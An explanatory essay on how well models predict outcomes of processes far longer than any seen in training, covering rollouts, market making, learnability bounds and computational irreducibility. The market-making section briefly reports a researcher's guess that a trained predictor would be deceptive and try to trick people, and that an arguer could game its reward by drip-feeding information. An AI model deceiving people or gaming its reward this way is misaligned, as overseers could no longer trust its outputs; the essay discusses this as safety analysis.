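# Predicting the endpoints of processes longer than any seen in training

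## The question and the ways a model can answer it

Machine-learning models can learn to forecast how a multi-step process ends, such as what a program prints, where a storm goes, or what a jury decides. They learn from processes that have already finished, most of which are short. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives two reasons: computation and memory needs grow with length, and long examples are rare. It is an open question how well these forecasts hold for processes ten, a hundred or a million times longer than any in the training data.

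One practical case is predicting human judgment. Suppose a model has learned from many recorded examples what people conclude about a question after an hour or a week of thought. Someone then asks it what the same people would conclude after a century of thinking, reading and arguing with one another. The answer could be very useful to anyone who must decide a moral or political question now but wants to decide it as they would after thinking it through. This case came up in discussion of AI safety via market making, a proposal to train a model to predict where a person's opinion settles after hearing arguments.

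Records of timed deliberation can be far shorter than an hour. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people to see whether quick judgments help to predict slow ones. On estimation puzzles, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it for another 60 seconds, and then for another 180. When they judged politicians' statements, the successive limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so even a "slow" judgment took eight minutes at most. Cost was one obstacle to collecting slower judgments. If finding the errors in a lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, nobody will pay for millions of such labels.

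### Terms

A *process* is a sequence of states, each produced from the one before. The *state* is everything about the process at one moment that affects what comes next. In a card game, it includes the cards in every hand and whose turn it is. The *step map* is the rule that turns one state into the next. It can stay the same throughout, as in long addition, where every column is added the same way, or it can change, as it may when a person picks up new methods of thinking while thinking.

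The *endpoint* is either the state in which the process stops or settles, or its state after a stated number of steps. "What would they conclude after a century?" fixes the number of steps, while "What would they conclude once they had stopped changing their minds?" gives a stopping rule. The two questions can have different answers.

The *training horizon* is the length of the longest process whose outcome the model saw in training. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, imagines a model that answers questions about the distant future throughout its training. Its developers can check its answers against the facts only for questions that resolve within about a month, and another model grades the rest by how good they look. The training horizon is then about a month, even if the model has written many ten-year forecasts, because it never saw the outcomes of those forecasts.

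The *extrapolation factor* is the length at which a model still works divided by its training horizon. Predicting the endpoint of a century-long process requires a factor of about 5,200 if the training horizon is a week, 880,000 if it is an hour, and 6.6 million if it is eight minutes. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on worked additions of numbers with up to five digits, giving them an external memory to read from as they went. Two of the networks then added thousand-digit numbers without error, a factor of 200 and the longest length tested. This result is remarkable, but addition is about as favourable a process as one could pick.

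### Direct prediction and rollout

A model can forecast an endpoint in two basic ways. *Direct prediction* goes from the start to the end without producing the states between. If x(0) is the starting state and T the number of steps, the model is a function G and the forecast is G(x(0), T). A *rollout* applies a learned step map F repeatedly, using each output as the next input. It computes F(x(0)), then F(F(x(0))), and so on, for T steps. If F models one hour of thought, a rollout of a century of thought would take about 880,000 applications.

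Statisticians have long used both rollouts and direct prediction on time series such as sales or temperatures. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports that a rollout uses the data more efficiently if the one-step model has the right form, while direct prediction is more robust if the form is wrong. But that robustness comes from fitting the direct model to recorded outcomes at the distance it has to predict, and there are no recorded outcomes beyond the training horizon.

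The standard direct method can't forecast past the distances it was trained on. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fitting a separate function for each distance, say steps 1 to 12, which leaves no function for step 13. The paper's alternative makes the distance an input, like T above, so it can forecast any step. Wolff and colleagues trained it on distances up to 12 and tested it up to 24 on five kinds of simulated random process, and it had a lower error than a rollout on all five. The margins were small (0.607 against 0.649 on a periodic process, 1.211 against 1.280 on one that drifts back to its mean), and the tests reached only twice the longest training distance. On the processes with no cycle, the forecasts past step 12 returned to the long-run average, which is often sensible but discards what is particular to the case.

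Both methods look much better when the training data include long outcomes. An insurer who predicts thirty-year survival from thirty years of records needs an extrapolation factor of only one, so success there is not evidence of how well either method would answer the century question.

### A worked example

The rule x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + 3 halves the current value and adds 3 at each step. Starting from x(0) = 0, it gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625 in the first four steps. If these are the only values recorded, the training horizon is 4. The process approaches 6, the only value the rule leaves unchanged, and is at about 5.98 by step 8.

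A direct predictor can fit a curve that maps the step number to the value. Exactly one cubic curve passes through the four points. A rollout predictor instead estimates the rule. It might get the form right but the multiplier slightly wrong, at 0.52 rather than 0.5.

| Step | True value | Cubic curve | Rollout with 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.625 | 5.793 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 6.000 | 6.012 |
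| 8 | 5.977 | 10.875 | 6.217 |
| 16 | 6.000 | 117.375 | 6.250 |
| 32 | 6.000 | 1,386.375 | 6.250 |

Anyone choosing between the cubic and the rollout based on the recorded steps would pick the cubic, because it fits them perfectly and the rollout is already off by 0.17 at step 4. The cubic is still slightly closer at step 5, but its predictions are useless by step 8.

The cubic fits the four values and joins them smoothly, but nothing in its formula represents halving or settling. Its other terms offset the t³/16 term up to step 4, but that term dominates later. This is a fault of the curve more than of direct prediction. The formula 6 − 6/2ᵗ also passes through all four points and gives the answer directly, and it stays correct at every later step. A predictor that had searched among curves of that form would have found it.

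The rollout uses a slightly wrong version of the right rule, and it fails in a different way. It settles, as the true process does, but at the wrong value, 3/0.48 = 6.25, which solves x = 0.52x + 3. If e is the gap between the rollout and the truth, and y is the rollout's current value, the next gap is 0.5e + 0.02y. Each step halves the old error, but the wrong multiplier adds 0.02y, which is about 0.125 once y is near 6.25. These effects balance at a gap of 0.25, so the error stays there whether the process runs for 32 steps or 32 million.

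The errors stay small in that example because halving shrinks them. If the true rule is instead x(t+1) = x(t) + 3, and the rollout uses a multiplier of 1.02 instead of 1, the same error of 0.02, it gives 12.36 after four steps, where the true value is 12. After forty steps it gives 181, where the true value is 120. Nothing shrinks the old errors, so they accumulate, and each makes the next one larger. This is usually called *compounding error*. In chaotic processes such as weather, the true rule itself magnifies small differences.

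The stopping rule also matters, even for a predictor with no error. If the original process counts as finished when a step changes the value by less than 0.5, it finishes at step 4 with a value of 5.625. With a threshold of 0.01, it finishes at step 10 with a value of 5.994. A model trained on endpoints recorded under the looser rule would learn to report a value other than the one the process is approaching.

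### Forward passes, chains of thought and distribution shift

Most of the models in this research are neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers and sends them through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers using weights learned in training. One trip from input to output is a *forward pass*. In an ordinary network, the designer fixes the number of layers and therefore the number of computations that can happen one after another, called the network's *serial depth*. This depth is the same whether a question is about four steps or four hundred.

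A *language model* is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To write, it runs a forward pass, adds a token to the text, and repeats this on the longer text. Most language models are transformers, in which the computation at each position can draw on all the earlier positions. In *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits the extra computing used for such steps with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

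Part of the explanation is serial depth. In the debate over *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, writers on both sides accept the mechanics: within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, but a written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A model that writes a thousand tokens gets a thousand passes in sequence, with the written text as the link between them. (Whether so narrow a link is enough for long learning is what they disagree about.)

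*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small experiment. The task is to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and division by 5, the answer is 0. A model can train on the final answer alone, or on a chain of thought that gives the remainder after each addition (2, 3, 3, 1, 0). With division by 2 and lists of up to 20 numbers, a transformer trained only on final answers failed to learn the task even from the largest training set, while 744 examples were enough when they included the intermediate remainders. The test lists were no longer than those in training, so the result also shows that including long processes in the training data does not by itself make their outcomes easy to predict.

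A language model that answers immediately is making a direct prediction, and one that writes out every state in turn is doing a rollout in text. Many chains of thought are neither. For example, a model asked about the result of a century of reflection could write two pages on the opinions people tend to eventually adopt without simulating anyone's thinking.

*Distribution shift* means that the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. A longer process involves some shift almost by definition, but where the shift occurs depends on the model. The cubic curve was fitted to steps no later than step 4 and had to predict step 8. The rollout didn't use step numbers. It had to handle values around 6 after training on values up to 5.6, which is a very small shift. A rollout is likely to fail when the process moves into states unlike any in the record, as presumably happens with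 a person who has studied for eighty years.

### The held-out-length test

In the basic experiment, researchers train a model on processes up to some length L and check that it does well on new examples of those lengths. They then test it at 2L, 4L, 8L and beyond, with everything else held fixed. Success on these longer processes is called *length generalization*.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the model must state who ends up with which ball. Training used 2 to 10 swaps, with only the final arrangement as the label. One network had seven separate layers, and the other had a single layer applied once per swap. Both scored 100% on new cases within the training range. At 11 to 19 swaps, the repeating network got 90.6% of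 arrangements entirely right and the seven-layer network 28.1%. At 20 to 40 swaps the figures were 4.6% and zero, and at 40 to 80 both were close to zero. As with the cubic, perfect accuracy within the training range did not reveal that the model would fail beyond it.

Whether a model "still works" at a given length depends on the accuracy required. The repeating network's extrapolation factor is a little under 2 if the threshold is 90% accuracy, and between 2 and 4 if it is 4%. Malach and colleagues list the greatest length at which each of their networks stays above 5% accuracy. On a logic puzzle with up to 10 parts in training, that length is 1,000 parts both for a network that was right 98% of the time and for one that was right about 5% of the time, so an extrapolation factor means little without the accuracy at that length. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent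 Models* (2025) uses a stricter standard, counting a language model as generalizing only if its predictions past the training length are never worse than its best predictions within it.

It is hard to vary length while holding everything else fixed. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) generated its long test sequences with the same transition rules as its training data to test only the effect of length, but the simple sequences common in training still became rare or vanished at greater lengths. Scoring can also become stricter. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained networks on problems shorter than 20 symbols, tested them at lengths from 20 to 60, and accepted an answer only if all of it was correct. That standard is harder to meet on longer problems in a task such as addition, where the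 answer grows with the problem. A model with an independent 99.9% chance of getting each digit right has only a 37% chance of getting a whole thousand-digit sum right. The ball-swapping task avoids this because its answer is always five colours.

The test also needs *endpoint labels*, recorded true outcomes, at every length it covers. For sums and swaps, a computer can generate them easily. For human judgment, an experimenter could train a model on ten minutes of thought and test it at twenty, forty and eighty minutes, or even a week with enough money and patient volunteers. Nobody can collect labels for a century of reflection, so applying the measured factor there would require some further reason to think that the hundredth year resembles the first week.

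## What short examples leave undecided about long ones

### Predicting where an opinion settles

*AI safety via market making* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, proposes a way to predict where a person's opinion will settle. The simplest version handles yes-or-no questions and uses two models, a predictor and an arguer. The predictor estimates the probability that the person will finally give to "yes". The arguer then writes an argument meant to move the predictor's next estimate as far as possible, in either direction. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate, and the arguer writes another. This repeats until the estimates stop changing or a set number of rounds has passed. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a probability, which serves as the endpoint label.

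Training scores each of the predictor's estimates against that label, so the predictor does best if its estimates reflect, from the first round, where the arguments will lead. Training scores the arguer by how far each argument moved the estimate. The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. A trader who could change the probability of an event would profit by pushing it away from the market price, so a stable price suggests that no action by the trader would move it. Here the person's opinion is the event and the arguments are the trader's actions.

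The arguer has to care only about the current round. If it planned ahead, it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces, which would also make the loops longer. After training, the developers throw the arguer away and keep the predictor. It reads a question and answers at once, which makes it a direct predictor of the endpoint of an argument that nobody holds. (Whether a settled opinion is also a correct one is a separate matter.)

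In a comment under Hubinger's post, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, asked what the predictor would do with a question that takes far longer to settle than any in its training. Dai gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have thought about that question for hundreds of years without settling it, and they still don't fully understand, for instance, the game theory of voting or what stops bad ideas from spreading under free speech.

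Dai noticed that what the predictor learns depends heavily on the stopping rule. If every training loop runs for a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to predict the person's opinion after that many rounds, and on a hard question this may reflect little beyond the person's background and temperament. If the loops run until the opinion settles, and the developers discard questions that take too long, the predictor has to extrapolate to those questions.

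Hubinger had the second arrangement in mind, and replied that the predictor's behaviour would depend on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows. The closest thing to an answer was to assume that networks tend to learn simple rules, find the simplest rule that fits the training data, and work out what it does on longer questions. Hubinger thought this reasoning usually points to a deceptive model, or at least an unintended one, though inspecting the model's internals during training might help.

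Dai pressed the point with the example of people who must decide quickly whether to support an AI-based system of government, but who would need orders of magnitude longer to reach a settled opinion than any training question took. Hubinger guessed that current methods, scaled up, would produce a model that tried to trick the people. But if the model did report a person's opinion after some number of steps, it seemed more likely to average over a random, exponentially distributed number of steps than to use a finite cutoff, which probably wouldn't be the simplest method.

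### Three rules that fit fast questions

Suppose the probability a person assigns to a claim after t rounds of argument is 0.2 + 0.7e^(−t/k). It starts at 0.9 and falls toward 0.2, and its distance from 0.2 shrinks to 37% of its previous value every k rounds. A predictor might report the limit, the probability at round 20, or the average probability over a random stopping time with a mean of 20 rounds. If the stopping time is exponentially distributed, that average is 0.2 + 0.7k/(k + 20).

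| Pace of the question | Report the limit | Report round 20 | Average, mean 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| k = 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| k = 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| k = 100 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

If all the training questions have k = 2 and the labels are settled opinions, the first two rules differ by 0.00003, but they give opposite answers on a question with k = 100.

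The averaging rule is easier to detect. About a tenth of its weight falls on the first two rounds, before even a fast opinion has finished moving, so it misses the fast labels by 0.06. But this error rules out only short averages. With a mean of 2,000 rounds, the rule gives 0.2007 when k = 2, which would pass, and a fairly accurate 0.23 when k = 100. It fails on even slower questions, giving 0.78 when k = 10,000. If Hubinger's guess is right, the predictor might extrapolate well for some distance past its training horizon, after which its predictions would move back toward the person's first impression.

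To distinguish "report the limit" from "report round 20", the developers need questions on which the opinion is still moving at round 20, and they need to run those loops until it settles. Adding more questions that settle quickly helps much less. Suppose reported opinions scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developers want the gap between the two rules to be twice the standard error. They need five questions if k = 10, about 240 if k = 5, and about 40 million if k = 2. Even then, they have only ruled out a cutoff at round 20. "Report round 1,000" fits all of these questions about as well as the limit does, and for any finite set of training loops, some later cutoff will also fit about as well.

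Another example from the same comment thread involves no curve-fitting. Someone has to say how many of N tossed coins came up heads. They can look at only one coin per round, and they count each unseen coin as half a head. If no training question has more than 20 coins, "count the heads" and "count the heads among up to 20 coins and add half the number of remaining coins" give the same answer to every training question. Given 1,000 coins of which 700 are heads, the first rule gives 700 and the second about 504.

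### Questions that do not settle in time

Discarding unsettled questions biases the training data toward those that settle quickly. Suppose the developers allow 20 rounds and count an opinion as settled once it is within 0.01 of its limit. A question with k = 2 settles at round 9, but one with k = 100 needs 425 rounds, so every question with k = 100 is discarded. A test set built the same way also lacks them, so the predictor can score almost perfectly without any information about slow questions.

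Questions that settle quickly may also differ in kind from those that take longer. When an opinion settles in nine rounds, a single fact or argument has often decided it. A predictor trained on such cases could learn that people adopt whatever view the first strong argument supports. That rule would hold for its training questions but quite possibly not for the question about democracy.

Developers could keep the unfinished loops and label them as unfinished. This helps, because an opinion recorded at 0.77 and still falling shows that round 20 is not always the end, but it gives little information about where the opinion will settle. For example, the k = 100 curve and the curve 0.5 + 0.4e^(−t/57) both start at 0.9, fall at almost the same speed, and are still within 0.01 of each other after 20 rounds, although the first ends at 0.2 and the second at 0.5.

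In practice nobody knows the limit in advance, so the developers have to judge from recent changes whether an opinion has settled. They may then include slow questions with false labels. When k = 100, the opinion never moves by more than 0.007 in a round, so a rule that stops at the first change below 0.01 would stop after one round and record 0.89 as the settled view. In the coin question, each coin moves the estimate by half a head until the last one, so the size of the changes doesn't show how near the end is. Some loops might never settle. One commenter objected that, whatever the person answers, the arguer may have something to say that would change it.

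The stopping rule matters a great deal in *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that ran the market-making loop with language models and no person. One copy of a model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and another copy wrote a one-sentence argument to shift that probability as much as possible. The loop ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another. The researchers measured how much accuracy changed between the first judgment and the last on five sets of factual, commonsense and ethical questions.

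Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. The averages for the GPT and Llama families ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Individual models ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20. So a few rounds of argument often improve answers, at least for some models.

But the experiment does not bear on Dai's question. Gho and colleagues prompted existing models and did not train a predictor on the outcomes of loops, so there was no training horizon to go beyond. All the tasks had known yes-or-no style answers, and the model that made the predictions was also the one whose opinion the arguments were changing. The threshold of 0.2 is also very loose. On the curve above, it would stop any question with k of 6 or more at the third judgment. With k = 6, the recorded opinion would be 0.70, although the limit is still 0.2.

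A test of market making on lengths not seen in training could start with coin-counting questions. The predictor would be trained on questions with up to ten coins and scored on questions with forty or four hundred.

### How long the training examples must be

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* examines how long training examples must be to determine a single rule. It assumes an ideal learner that sees the correct answer for every input up to some length and picks the simplest rule that fits. This learner needs the shortest length for which any two different rules, up to a given complexity, disagree on at least one input of that length or shorter. No learner can succeed with shorter examples in the worst case, because two different rules would fit all the data and it would have to guess between them.

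The clearest result is for *finite automata*, machines that read symbols one at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. If the true rule needs at most c states, examples of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify it. For example, an automaton needs two states to check whether a string has an even number of 1s. It needs 41 to check only the first 20 symbols, because it must also track its position. Developers who somehow knew that the true rule needed at most five states could exclude the 41-state rule, learn the true one from strings of up to eight symbols, and trust it at any length. If they had to allow for 41 states, they would need strings of up to 80 symbols.

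The appeal to simplicity is strongest here, because a cutoff requires extra states and a limit on the number of states rules it out. The ideal learner's developers need to know c to tell whether their examples were long enough, though the learner itself doesn't. Nobody has such a number for how people change their minds.

For *context-free grammars*, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets, some finite length is enough at each level of complexity, but the same paper proves that no algorithm can calculate a length that is always enough. If one could, we could decide whether any two grammars produce the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all grammars.

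Transformers fall between these cases. Theorists often study them through *C-RASP*, a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier symbols meet some condition and compare the counts. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* shows that for simple one-layer programs, the length needed grows at most with the square of the largest number in the program. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, it grows at most as a power of that number that depends on how many comparisons the first layer makes. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is no computable bound for two-layer programs without those restrictions. The proof turns each equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has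 one.

Transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision do have a computable bound, but Yang and colleagues show that it is exponential in the size of the program. For example, a program that accepts strings with exactly a million a's has to contain the number one million, which takes only 20 binary digits. No string shorter than a million symbols distinguishes this program from one that accepts nothing. A cutoff at round one million also adds only about 20 digits to a program, so a learner biased toward short programs is only slightly biased against the cutoff. Doubling the cutoff adds about one more digit but doubles the length of the examples needed to detect it.

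These results assume that the learner sees every example up to the required length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, study what happens when the number of examples is also limited. For fixed-precision transformers, they find a threshold length below which no number of examples guarantees success on longer inputs. Just above this threshold, a guarantee may require an enormous number of examples, because very few short ones show the behaviour that matters. Making the examples somewhat longer reduces the number needed exponentially, until most of them are informative and making them longer no longer helps.

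Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task and tested them at five times the training length. One task was to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about 3 times in a million, and a random string of 75 letters does about 92% of the time. For the same total amount of training text, fewer and longer examples often worked better than many short ones. If human deliberation is similar, a few hundred records of people thinking for a month could be more useful than millions of five-minute records. However, their theorem covers only fixed-precision transformers and doesn't directly apply to people.

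### Simple for which learner?

Unlike an ideal learner, a neural network has no stated measure of complexity. The earlier check for an even number of a's, limited to strings with at most 100 of them, is a short rule in English and needs few states in an automaton that ignores the limit. But the programs that correspond to fixed-precision transformers can't take remainders, so they must list every even count from 0 to 100. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why transformers fail to extrapolate on even quite small versions of the task. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed is exponential in the length of the list. For "more than 100 a's", where the program only has to contain the number 100, the bound is far smaller, and transformers extrapolate almost perfectly.

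Another measure of a rule's simplicity is the share of possible networks that implement it. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculated the share of all weight settings, within fixed limits, that make a one-layer transformer solve a task on every input of length n. When the task is to report the first symbol, the share doesn't shrink as n grows. When the task is to report the symbol at a requested position, the share falls as 1/n³, so it is a thousandth as large for inputs ten times as long. After training on inputs of up to 51 symbols, the networks were tested on inputs ten times that length. They were 100% accurate on the first task and 60% accurate on the second, where guessing gives 50%.

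Zhu and Chiang then changed how the network represents positions, so that the share fell only as 1/n, and accuracy rose to 85%. The task and its description in English were the same, but the change of design made the right rule easier to find. (The measure isn't perfect: on a majority-vote task, one design did at least as well as another despite a share that shrank faster.)

The same goes for the three rules above. For a network that fits a formula to the person's opinion, the limit is just the constant 0.2, and reporting round 20 requires an extra term. A network that simulates the rounds one by one can reach round 20 by repeating a step 20 times, but to report the limit it has to detect that nothing more will change. Hubinger's view that a finite cutoff is not the simplest rule could be right for the first network and wrong for the second.

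Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether networks agree on the simplest rule. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, using only strings for which the rules "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested brackets" gave the same answer. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of this kind. The researchers then tested the transformers on strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. These strings were no longer than the training strings, so the experiment tested ambiguity, not length.

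Some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small and is often thought to favour simple rules, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers and nesting more common in those with two. The random starting weights also affected which rule a network followed. A few networks judged the new strings by their first bracket alone, a rule that gets half of the negative training examples wrong. They had learned not to use this rule on strings like those in training, but still used it on others. This is a problem for any argument that assumes networks follow the simplest rule that fits the data, because the rule these networks applied to new strings didn't fit the data.

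Chance also affects how networks extrapolate to longer examples. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), researchers trained networks on additions of up to 16 digits and on related tasks of up to 32 digits. Accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits varied considerably between five runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two predictors trained on the same fast questions could therefore be equally accurate in training and still give 0.20 and 0.77 for the same slow question.

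It may be possible to tell such predictors apart by looking inside them, as Hubinger suggested. Li and colleagues found that some networks had attention patterns that tracked whether brackets were nested. These patterns, measured only on ordinary strings, usually predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule on the new ones. The patterns did not always cause the behaviour, and disabling some of them made a network follow the rule more closely. But to confirm that the patterns were a reliable sign, the researchers needed labelled strings on which the two rules gave different answers, and we have no such labelled examples for a century of reflection.

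## When an endpoint can be found without following the process

A model that has learned the right rule still has to compute the endpoint. If a process takes 880,000 steps and the model has a hundred layers, it can do this in one pass only if there is a *shortcut*, a way to compute the endpoint in far fewer sequential steps than the process takes. Algebra can sometimes merge many steps into one. Other processes settle into an endpoint that a model can find without following the path, and for some, people have recorded enough endpoints for a model to learn from them directly.

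### Merging steps

The rule x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + 3 from the worked example has the form ax + b. Applying a rule of this form twice gives a²x + (ab + b), which has the same form. Two steps of the example therefore equal one step of x/4 + 4.5, and four steps equal one step of x/16 + 5.625. Merging a rule with itself doubles the number of steps it covers, so doing this 20 times covers 1,048,576 steps. Covering exactly 880,000 steps takes 19 doublings and eight more mergers to combine the rules whose step counts add up to that total. This method, *repeated squaring*, works for any linear recurrence. If the state has several variables, a becomes a matrix (a table of numbers).

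The method depends on the merged rule staying about as small as the original. The rule x(t+1) = x(t)² + 1 grows as steps are merged. Two steps give a formula with x⁴ in it, three give x⁸, and twenty give x to the power 1,048,576. Writing out that last formula takes far more work than running the twenty steps.

Sometimes a change of variable can provide a shortcut, even for a chaotic process. The rule x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) is chaotic and also produces huge formulas. But if the starting value is sin²θ, the value after t steps is sin²(2ᵗθ), because each step doubles the angle. Each doubling loses one binary digit of precision in θ, so a forecast a thousand steps ahead requires knowing the starting angle to about a thousand binary digits.

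Among cellular automata, a process with such an algebra can differ only slightly from one without it. A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once according to their own values and those of their two neighbours. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. After two steps, a cell depends on the cells two places to its left and right, and on its own old value twice, once through each neighbour. The two copies cancel, so two steps of Rule 90 are the same as one step of the rule with neighbours two places away. The same argument gives jumps of 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps give the row a million steps later.

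Rule 110 is also simple. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour is 1, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all 1. But nothing cancels in this rule, and Cook (2004), in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, proved that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that it does so with only a polynomial slowdown, which makes predicting its cells *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation.

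If many parallel processors could predict Rule 110 in very few sequential steps, they could therefore also solve every problem in P in very few sequential steps. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but no one has proved it. The conjecture is written P ≠ NC. NC is the class of problems that a reasonable number of parallel processors can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size.

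### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, who catalogued these automata, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than it takes to run the process. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that irreducibility is common in nature and in simple programs. If human reflection is irreducible, no predictor can reliably report its exact result without doing about as much work as the reflection itself takes.

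No general method can work out, in far fewer than t steps, whether any given program will print "yes" or "no" by step t. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and prints the opposite of the prediction. The program would finish before step t, and the prediction would be wrong. This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. A weaker version of the limit applies to Rule 110, because it can run any program with a polynomial slowdown.

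The theorem applies to a predictor that must handle every program, so it doesn't settle whether a particular process can be predicted without following it. One such process is Rule 30, in which each cell takes its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The pattern looks random, and Wolfram has long considered it a leading candidate for irreducibility. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth value in its middle column takes at least about n units of work, which was still a conjecture at the time.

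Small shortcuts always exist. For example, a computer could jump ten steps at a time by using a table of what every block of 30 cells becomes ten steps later. Irreducibility can therefore only mean that no *large* shortcut exists.

The theorem also limits total work, whereas a shortcut reduces the number of sequential steps. A million processors working for a thousand steps do as much work as one processor working for a billion. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a trade is always possible, which is the P versus NC question again.

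Finally, these results concern exact answers. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, grouped the cells of several automata into blocks and kept only a summary of each block. For some automata, the summaries followed a simpler rule, which could be predictable even when the full pattern was irreducible. One of the automata they simplified can run any program. This seems to me the most important qualification for predicting reflection, because we usually want to predict a person's verdict, and almost never everything they were thinking at the time. But a summary helps only if it contains enough to determine later summaries, and nobody knows whether a short description of a person's opinions does.

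### Rearranging five objects in a fixed number of layers

To study limits on serial depth, complexity theorists use circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. Two classes matter here:

- *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Their gates can count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a threshold.
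- *NC¹* contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates of only two inputs, if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

In both classes, the number of gates can grow no faster than a power of the input's length. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) cites earlier proofs that transformers are in TC⁰ if their depth is fixed and the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly, this is because attention can add up information from all earlier positions at once, but only a fixed number of times in a row.

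Counting is enough to find the endpoint of many long processes. In the remainder task of Ebrahimi and colleagues, for example, the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, and a TC⁰ circuit can find the remainder for a list of any length. Their transformer still failed to learn the task from final answers, so the existence of a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

Order matters when the steps are rearrangements. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB. Mathematicians use *S₅* to mean the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, together with the operation of doing one rearrangement after another. In *S₅ composition*, also called the S₅ word problem, the input is a list of rearrangements and the answer is the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing them all in order. The ball-swapping test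 of Jung and colleagues is an example.

S₅ composition has the same kind of shortcut as ax + b. A circuit can merge the first rearrangement with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, and then merge the results in pairs until one is left. Each result is still one of the 120 rearrangements. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a thousand rearrangements take 10 rounds and 880,000 take 20. This places the problem in NC¹.

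In 1989 David Barrington proved that S₅ composition, which means composing rearrangements of five objects, is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed number of counting layers could solve it at every length, the class of problems such layers can solve would be the same as NC¹. Five is the smallest number of objects for which composition is this hard. With four or fewer, one can break the rearrangements into stages in which order doesn't matter, so counting is enough. As Lee notes, transformers of constant depth have shortcuts for all such cases.

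*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers the case where a forecaster only needs to be right most of the time, using a closely related problem limited to the 60 rearrangements made of an even number of swaps. If small constant-depth circuits fail on at least one input at every sufficiently large length, their average accuracy on this problem also has an upper limit.

All this assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which is still a conjecture as far as published work shows. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so the conjecture's status needed checking. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 3 November 2026) describes what any separation of the two classes would imply, but doesn't cite one. Lee's paper of 18 November calls the separation the "standard conjecture".

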